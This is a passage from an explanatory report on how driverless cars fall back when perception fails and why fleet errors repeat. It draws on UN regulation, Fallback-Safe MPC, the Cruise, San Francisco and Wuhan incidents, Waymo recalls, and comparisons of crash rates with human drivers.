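The UN's newer regulation covers far more vehicles. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026 as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists it as number 185, applying to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case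 showing that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, so the safety case has to cover the fallback too. GlobalAutoRegs records that delegates were still changing the fallback requirements in June.

In early December 2026 the regulation was not yet in force. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them. The rules quoted in a United Nations notice (2026) also exempt any country that gives notice that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it on the starting date. The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Countries outside the UN approval system, such as the United States and Canada, can write that text into their own law.

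### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

A car has several possible responses, and they differ mainly in how much it still has to perceive.

| Response | Typical trigger | What the car must still perceive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Fog, or a sensor with reduced range | Everything, but over a shorter distance | The car does not detect that its range has shrunk |
| Drive on with fewer functions | One channel lost, another still working | Everything on the rest of the route | A second fault occurs when there is no spare channel |
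| Leave the road | A fault on a motorway that still allows driving | Lanes, traffic and an exit | The exit is too far away or blocked |
| Stop on the shoulder | The trip cannot continue | The next lane, the shoulder and anyone on it | The shoulder is missing or occupied |
| Stop in the lane | The car cannot trust its perception or its planner | Almost nothing, if it follows a stored path | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks the road |
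| Request remote help | The system is unsure how to proceed | Enough to show the scene and check the advice | The answer is late, wrong or never comes |

Slowing down is the mildest response and often a very effective one. With a pedestrian 25 m ahead, the car in the earlier example could tolerate a miss of only 0.12 s at 15 m/s but 2.4 s at 7.5 m/s, because at the lower speed its braking distance is a quarter as long and it approaches the pedestrian half as fast.

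Stopping in the lane needs the least perception, so it may be the only response left after a serious perception failure. But it also leaves the car in the worst place, in the path of following traffic. Fog that blinds the sensors and triggers the stop can also make the stopped car harder for other drivers to see. If they can see only 80 m, a driver following at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 m to stop, and would hit the stationary car at more than 60 km/h.

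Leaving the road avoids this, but only if the vehicle can still drive well. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that if nobody answered a truck's request for remote help, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. That seems sound if the truck asked for help because of an unusual road closure and can still detect a way out. If it asked because it could not interpret its surroundings, leaving the freeway may be as difficult as carrying on.

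### What remote workers can and can't do

Robotaxi companies employ people to help their cars in ambiguous situations. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo explains that its remote workers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They respond when a car sends a question, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

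*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers of seven American developers. Their average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the longest delay any company reported was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's remote workers can also drive a car, at up to 10 mph. But most remote workers only advise a car that drives itself, and for them such a delay probably matters much less than how long a request waits before anyone looks at it. None of the companies disclosed how often its cars need help.

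All seven said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But according to Senator Markey's office, NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car that requests help because it can't judge a scene is poorly equipped to check the answer. The worker may not be an independent channel either, since the pictures come from the car's own cameras. If mud covers a lens, it blocks that camera's view for both the detector and the worker.

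### Four assumptions behind every fallback

However the car responds, the fallback protects people only if four things are true:

- **The car detects the fault.** In the design that Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe, a backup module takes over when a detector reports a problem in the primary one. If the detector reports nothing, the primary module stays in control, however wrong its output is.
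- **It detects the fault in time.** Uber's software in Tempe recognised an emergency 1.2 s before the impact, too late for an ordinary stop.
- **The fallback does not depend on what failed.** If the object list omits a cyclist on the shoulder, a pull-over planned from the same list can hit the cyclist.
- **The end state is safe.** A stationary car can still be in the path of a lorry or an ambulance.

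The chance that a fallback works is the product of four conditional probabilities, each calculated for the cases in which the previous conditions held. Suppose, for illustration, that the car detects 99% of faults, detects 95% of those in time, then completes the manoeuvre in 95% of cases and ends up somewhere safe in 90% of those. The result is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80

so one fault in five ends badly, although no single figure looks alarming. Averages taken over all faults would also be misleading here, because fog can lower all four probabilities at once.

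### Keeping an escape route open at every step

Designers often assume that a safe fallback will exist whenever the monitor triggers one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that guarantees this under stated conditions. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. The paper's version permits only steps that leave the robot an escape route it could follow without its main perception system.

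The method begins by defining how large an error the controller can tolerate. If x is the robot's true state and x̂ is the estimate from perception, the error is

e = x − x̂

and the perception-error set, E, contains every error that the designer counts as tolerable. For a simulated aircraft taxiing on a runway, Sinha and colleagues allowed up to 1.3 m sideways and 7° in heading. Any error outside the set is a perception fault. Choosing a larger set makes the robot move more cautiously all the time, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

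The designer also defines a recovery set, the states in which the robot can remain safe without perception. For a drone, this might be every landed position that isn't on a road. For the aircraft, it is any stopped position on the runway.

At each time step, the controller then calculates two plans:

1. The normal plan uses the perception estimate and heads for the goal.
2. The fallback plan uses only measurements that survive a perception failure, such as speed from wheel sensors. It has to stay within the safety limits and end in the recovery set, whichever error in E is present and whatever disturbance occurs within known bounds.

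Both plans must start with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next time step, the robot has already taken the first step of its fallback plan and carries out the rest, so it doesn't have to plan a fallback using the estimate that set off the alarm. If no action on the way to the goal leaves a fallback available, the controller has to change the normal plan, for example by slowing down.

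### Calibrating the alarm

The monitor computes an anomaly score, which in the aircraft tests measured how poorly a network trained on clear-weather images could reconstruct the current image. To set the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded complete runs and took the score at the first perception fault in each. They then adjusted the monitor so that only a chosen share of those faults, δ, would go undetected. With n recorded faults, the chance of missing the first fault in a new run is at most

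δ + 1/(n + 1)

provided that the new faults come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Because the method uses only one moment from each run, it requires only that the runs be independent of each other. Unlike simple tracking rules, it can therefore handle strong correlation between successive images. The tester needs at least 20 examples of faults to bring the bound down to 5%, which is easy in a simulator, but about a million to bring it down to one in a million. The method is useful for adapting a system to a new airport or city, but proving very low failure rates remains difficult.

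### The drone and aircraft experiments

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that lost its vision while landing. A controller that assumed perception would keep working crashed. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, had kept a path back into open air and flew the drone away. In another test, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had a plan for landing safely on the far side. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure, it came down in the road. Fallback-Safe MPC had a perfect fault monitor in both tests, so they show the value of planning ahead but not what happens when the monitor misses a fault.

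The aircraft tests used a realistic monitor. The perception network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the simulator added rain, snow or darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed within the calculated bound, and false alarms were close to zero even with the bound set at 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs that ended in a fallback, it would have failed without one.

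### Why an undetected error voids the guarantee

The proof requires every perception error before the switch to lie within E. Suppose the network places the aircraft 2 m to the right of the centre line. The controller allows for an error of 1.3 m, so it prepares a stop that is safe from anywhere up to 3.3 m to the right. If the error is 3.5 m and the monitor raises no alarm, the aircraft is 5.5 m to the right, and the controller has never checked whether it could stop safely from there. An alarm a few steps later may not help, because the stored plan also came from a wrong estimate.

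The guarantee also requires that the fallback measurements always be accurate, and it can weaken if the weather causes different faults from those in the calibration runs. The recovery set is a further difficulty for cars, because the simulated aircraft was safe as long as it stopped on the runway, while the safety of a car stopped in a traffic lane depends on the drivers behind it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

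On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

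Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. As a result, the car began to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The system briefly detected the woman's legs in a side camera's view but did not classify or track them as part of a pedestrian.

The car detected a collision and stopped, and it would have avoided the dragging if it had stayed there. But it had not correctly identified what it had hit or where the pedestrian was, and it needed that information to pull over safely. It could have stayed still without it. Cruise later changed the software so that cars would remain stationary after this kind of collision.

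The original choice had some justification, since a robotaxi that stays stopped in its lane after every light bump exposes its passengers and other drivers to a second crash. But pulling over is safe only if the car can establish that nobody is under or beside it. After hitting an object it can't identify, the car should assume it can't establish this.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

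On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

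A filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars handle them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | It starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | It suspends the ride service and speeds up the recall |

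Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates how many cars were waiting at dark signals for an answer.

Even so, the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. From July 2026, a state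 law limits the wait to reach a human on such lines to 30 seconds.

The cars generally recognised the dark signals, so perception was not the main problem. Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for each car on its own. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car typically pulls over if it can't reach a remote worker in time, and the report cites Waymo's letter on this point. In December, some Waymo cars instead stopped in their lanes at the intersections while they waited, and this fallback was repeated across a third of the city.

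### How a queue built for scattered requests overflows

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That many workers can be enough if the cars need help at different times.

Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a worker one minute. The fleet then sends an average of 50 requests a minute, and the workers can answer 70. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 7, the square root of 50. More than 70 would arrive in only about one minute out of 300, and the workers would soon catch up.

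Suppose 800 cars reach dark traffic signals within ten minutes and each sends one extra request. These request figures are invented because no company publishes real ones.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Backlog after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50 | 70 | None |
| 800 cars each send an extra request | 130 | 70 | 600 |
| Only one in ten of them does | 58 | 70 | None |

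In the second case, the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute. It reaches 140 less than two and a half minutes after the surge begins, and a new request then has to wait two minutes, the regulator's threshold for a stoppage. By the end of the ten minutes, the wait is 8.6 minutes. The workers need another half hour to clear the queue, because ordinary requests keep arriving and they can answer only 20 more a minute than come in. If all cities share the same workers, a car in Phoenix with an unrelated problem also has to wait.

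The calculation favours the company because it assumes only one extra request per car. A car that gets an answer may soon reach another dark signal and need help again. Stationary cars also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that staff might have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Staffing for the average is the same mistake as multiplying the error rates of channels that share a cause. Doubling the staff to 140 would prevent the queue in this example, though most would have little to do on an ordinary day.

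Waymo can now mark a whole region as having lost power, so that its cars send remote staff fewer requests about dark signals and one human decision replaces hundreds. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. Both changes address power cuts, but an earthquake or a sudden set of road closures would cause different problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

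### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis operated by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video described in a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped. Many had stopped in the middle of the road, and EVMagz reports that some were on elevated highways.

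Nobody was injured. According to GDN Online, the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. The supposedly safe stop left them to choose between sitting in a stationary car on a busy road and walking across it.

Police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. Customer service staff mentioned network problems to local media, but Baidu had given no official cause when the first reports appeared. If a network failure was the cause, each car may have responded to the lost connection as designed. Stopping can be tolerable for one car but still block a road when a shared service fails and a hundred cars stop at once. China afterwards suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

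Crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display, rather than a technical fault, caused a smaller stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. About a dozen Waymo cars were trapped, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Some waited so long that their batteries ran flat, and then neither a software update nor a remote worker could move them. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars, and tow trucks removed others. The city now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

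## What crashes, recalls and mileage records show about repeated errors

In Wuhan and in San Francisco, many robotaxis stopped because they all had the same problem at the same time. Cars in a fleet can also fail in the same way on different days and in different cities, because they run the same software.

### Why a fleet repeats one error

When one robotaxi misreads a lane closure, another with the same software release, sensors and maps will usually misread it too, whereas a human driver may well read it correctly even if the previous driver did not. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if a program fails on a given input with probability θ, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ², but two copies of the same program both fail with probability θ. Real cars arrive at different angles and in different traffic, so they never receive quite the same data, but their errors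 are still likely to be highly correlated.

The number of failures to expect from a flaw in the software is

miles driven × encounters per mile × chance of failure in each encounter

In 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Suppose the software always mishandles a situation that comes up once in a million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet that situation about once every 83 years, but the fleet would mishandle it about twice a week.

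Regulators also use this reasoning for automated fleets, although they could infer little about other drivers from one human driver's offence. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation on the basis of one incident, in which a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus. The agency noted that the fleet had reached 100 million miles that July and concluded that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

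The shared software also has an advantage, because one update can correct every car.

### Sorting recalls by what went wrong

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, and the cars stay in service. Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to the TechCrunch report in Off the Kuff's *Another Waymo recall*, and it filed two more in November.

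These reports can serve as case studies, with the caution that Waymo wrote them. In a perception failure, the car misses an object or a marking, or puts it in the wrong place. In an interpretation failure, the car detects the object but misinterprets what it means or mispredicts where it is going. In a decision failure, the car interprets the situation well enough but selects a bad action. Redundant sensors help only with perception failures. If camera, lidar and radar all detect a school bus correctly, adding a fourth sensor will not fix a planner that fails to wait for it.

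| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Interpretation |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Perception or decision (not stated) |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars moved off while a school bus still showed its stop signals | Interpretation, then decision |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater, then drove into it | Mainly decision |
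| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 cars entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, decision or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | Recognition and decision |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of a police officer | Interpretation |

The eighth recall, in 2024, followed a low-speed collision with a telephone pole. Waymo updated both the software and the map to fix the problem (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*).

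### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

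The cars had detected the pickup but predicted its motion wrongly. Waymo (2024) attributed this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the truck. Tracking over time could not correct the error, because the pickup stayed at the same odd angle in every frame. A second sensor would probably have confirmed where the pickup was without improving the prediction. A monitor that checked which space was occupied, without using the predicted motion, would have been more likely to help.

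Waymo fairly called the likelihood of meeting such a vehicle "exceptionally low", but a collision was not rare once a car had met one. Suppose a car comes across a pickup towed like this once in ten million miles, hits it every time, and drives two miles in the minutes in question. Its chance of a collision is then one in five million. The product rule, which assumes the collisions are independent, gives a chance of one in 25 trillion that two particular cars both crash. But after the first car hit the pickup, the second only had to drive up behind the same pickup to hit it too.

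Waymo began sending out new software nine days later and had updated all 444 cars by 12 January 2024.

### Gates and chains

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how the car detected the object or how it responded, without saying which, so they can't be sorted by cause.

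A chain across a driveway reflects few laser pulses and covers few pixels, so a camera and a lidar could plausibly both miss it. If both did, these collisions are examples of joint misses that would be extremely rare under the product rule. They are not evidence of joint misses if the sensors detected the chain and the planner treated it as harmless.

Waymo rolled the update out to its whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, so the report doesn't show whether that car already had the new software. Waymo says only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

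### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then set off again too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software has a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and a release dated 20 August changed how it predicts what other road users intend. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and drove the car on to clear the way.

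Two features that each seem sensible interacted badly. The rule had been in the software before without causing this behaviour, and Waymo says the sensors were fully functional throughout. Comparing the channels would not have raised an alarm, because every channel located the bus correctly.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. The company identified the behaviour in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 citations and no collisions from the period.

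The school bus violations continued. The Austin school district had listed 19, at least five of them after Waymo assured it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

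These later incidents may have different causes. Federal investigators found that in one case a car had relied on wrong information from a remote worker. Even a correct repair of the priority rule would not have prevented a car from committing the same offence for that reason.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

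This looks like a decision failure, since Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected the hazard. Perception may also have contributed, because no sensor on the car directly measures the depth of muddy water. The software therefore had to choose a response without confirmation that the road was passable. Slowing down is a good response to most uncertainty, but a poor one if the car still drives into the possible hazard.

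Waymo had no software fix ready when it filed the recall. On the day of the incident, it stopped its cars from driving at times and places where flooding was more likely on faster roads. This restriction narrows the operational design domain, as excluding fog did in the earlier example, and protects the car only where Waymo predicts the flood. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

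### Freeway construction zones

The longest series of repeated errors occurred on freeways. The dates through June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones come from press accounts of the November recall and the restriction by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix |
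| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | It updates the software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
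| 6 November | Another update, meant to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The 13 incidents in April and May fell on three days. If the incidents had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more on any one day would have been about one in two million. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of that time, but even with only 20 days of normal driving, the chance would have been about one in 50,000. The obvious explanation is that the cars met the same closures with the same software.

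Clustering also makes an incident rate harder to estimate. Thirteen independent incidents would have a standard error of about √13, or 3.6. If each day's incidents are a single event with several cars in it, the standard error is about

√(1² + 5² + 7²) = 8.7

so the 13 incidents are much weaker evidence about the next few months than 13 separate ones would be. The same holds for good news. A fleet that has gone a month without entering a construction zone may simply not have met a closure of the awkward kind.

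In the June report, Waymo says that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. For Phoenix, it says that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. The sensors may still have detected those signs, because a car can detect a sign or a row of cones and fail to work out that the lane behind it is closed. But the sensors may also have missed them. In Cao and colleagues' recordings, 39% of the traffic cones were found by neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector.

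The new software in the June remedy slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so this protection depends on the recognition that had failed. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance. This seems sounder because a road agency's schedule of closures is close to being an independent channel. Glare, training data and the arrangement of the cones don't affect the schedule, though it doesn't cover unannounced closures.

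### November's recalls and California's restriction

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each of the two November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, including both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave 3,871. That is the figure in the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways, so someone seems to have copied the number from the wrong recall.

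*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both recognition and response. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy.

California's DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway driving before Waymo filed. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars while they were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It called the driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard", pointing to the workers and equipment in the construction zones. According to CBS News, the DMV also noted that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections in the summer. The new restriction will stay until Waymo shows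 that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states, but its California service continues on ordinary streets.

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

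A tracker makes much the same mistake when it deletes a pedestrian who has walked behind a van. Here the car lost an instruction, which should remain in force until the officer changes it, even while the officer is out of sight. The crossing traffic blocked every sensor's view of the officer, so adding another sensor to the roof would not have helped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash.

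### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the clearest case of a suspected perception failure. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It now covers the nine crashes mentioned earlier, and as of late 2026 NHTSA had not established a defect.

If the software fails to notice that its cameras can't see, a radar would probably help in fog or dust, because it could detect an object the cameras had missed, and the disagreement would be a warning. More cameras would help much less. Low sun can affect every Tesla heading west in the same city on the same evening, so it is a common cause of failure across cars as well as across the cameras of one car.

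Nine crashes is a small number for software in so many cars, but it is a poor estimate of how often the cameras fail, because the human driver usually takes over before a crash and those takeovers leave no crash report. The number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust isn't public, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

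In December 2025, BGR reported Waymo's claim that its cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. By June 2026, Waymo's figure for crashes with serious injuries or worse was 92% fewer, according to Engadget. Rivers gives a more recent figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Going from 92% to 95% fewer removes more than a third of the remaining crashes.

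Those are company figures. The peer-reviewed evidence also comes from Waymo's researchers, but it describes the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied driverless trips up to January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage from Waymo. They calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types.

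Waymo had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with an injury were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

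This is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause little harm where they drive. Even the lower end of the interval for injuries at intersections is an 87% reduction, and no plausible error in the human benchmark would remove a difference that large. An outside analysis would be even more convincing, particularly if the analysts could check the mileage. For *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. The number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because many more cars were on the road.

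### How the recalls and the crash rate can both be right

The incidents behind the recalls hardly appear in injury statistics. Nobody was hurt in the collisions with the pickup or with the gates and chains, and the flooded car was empty. The school bus citations involved no collisions, and Waymo reported none in the closed freeway lanes.

The low rate of injuries so far is due partly to the cars' abilities and partly to luck. Waymo points out that a car that passed a school bus could still detect a child and brake. But somebody may be standing in the lane each time a car drives at speed through a construction zone, and the injury rate so far doesn't measure how likely such errors are to injure someone.

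A low crash rate may also be due largely to factors other than redundant perception. Waymo credits its cars with reducing crashes that result from "human impairment, distraction, or error". Eliminating drunk and distracted driving could make an automated car much safer than the average driver even if its camera and lidar often missed the same objects.

### Why mileage cannot show that channels fail independently

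A crash count reveals little about correlation between subsystems' errors, as the 2017 proposal for three voting subsystems shows. Waymo's 200 million miles represent nearly 7 million hours of driving. In that time, subsystems that just met the target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous joint mistakes per hour would have made about 0.007 on average. With a correlation of 0.01, they could have made about five.

If each joint mistake were identified, five would be easy to tell from none. In a crash count, most would be missing because they would not have led to a crash, and the rest would be hard to distinguish from crashes with other causes. A company with the sensor recordings can check each channel's output in its incidents, but the public figures don't include that information.

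### Deaths, new roads and new software

Fatal crashes are so rare that the present mileage is too low to show whether automated fleets have fewer of them than human drivers. If human drivers have one per 100 million miles, roughly the national average, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without any to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If it had one fatal crash, it would need about 470 million. A fleet with exactly the human rate would have a 14% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash. A fair comparison would also need the human rate on the same roads, which may be lower than the national rate. In that case, the fleet would need even more miles.

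Miles driven on city streets provide little evidence about safety on freeways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in several cities in late 2025, when its fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles. Within seven months, it had to recall the cars over problems with construction zones. Freeway lane closures look different from roadworks on a street, and cars meet them at much higher speed, so Waymo's mileage record, though accurate, contained very little evidence about how the cars would handle them.

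The same is true of new software. The release behind the school bus violations was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it. At two million miles a week, that is some 14 million miles. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has driven 100 million miles with an injury rate 80% below the human one, and then drives 14 million on a release that is no better than a human driver. The rate over the whole period, as a share of the human rate, is

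(100 × 0.2 + 14 × 1.0) ÷ 114 ≈ 0.30

The published record would still be 70% better than that of human drivers, even though the current software would be no better than they are. Reporting each release separately would avoid this, but each figure would be based on far fewer miles and have a much wider confidence interval.

### What public records leave out

Recall reports have a space for the cause of the defect, but it is blank or marked "NR", for "not reported", in the five reports on the pickup, the barriers, the school buses, the flood and the construction zones. The descriptions elsewhere in these reports are often informative, but none gives the separate outputs of the camera, lidar and radar. The sixteen collisions with gates and chains could have been some of the best public evidence on shared misses, because these objects are thin and hard to see, but they can't be used that way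 without the separate sensor outputs.

Recalls are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that someone noticed, that happened more than once or looked alarming, and that the company or NHTSA judged to be a defect. If two channels both missed a pedestrian for a second on an otherwise empty street, the error would not appear. Decision failures may be easier to notice than perception failures, because a car that passes a school bus does so in front of witnesses and often a camera. So the small number of clear perception failures among Waymo's recalls is only weak evidence that its sensors rarely miss the same thing at the same time.

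Crash investigations can reveal more. The NTSB published each label that Uber's software gave the pedestrian in Tempe, and Exponent's report provided similar detail about the Cruise crash in San Francisco. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. If the NTSB publishes that car's recorded data too, we may learn when each sensor first detected the child.

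## How a safety case can be made without assuming independence

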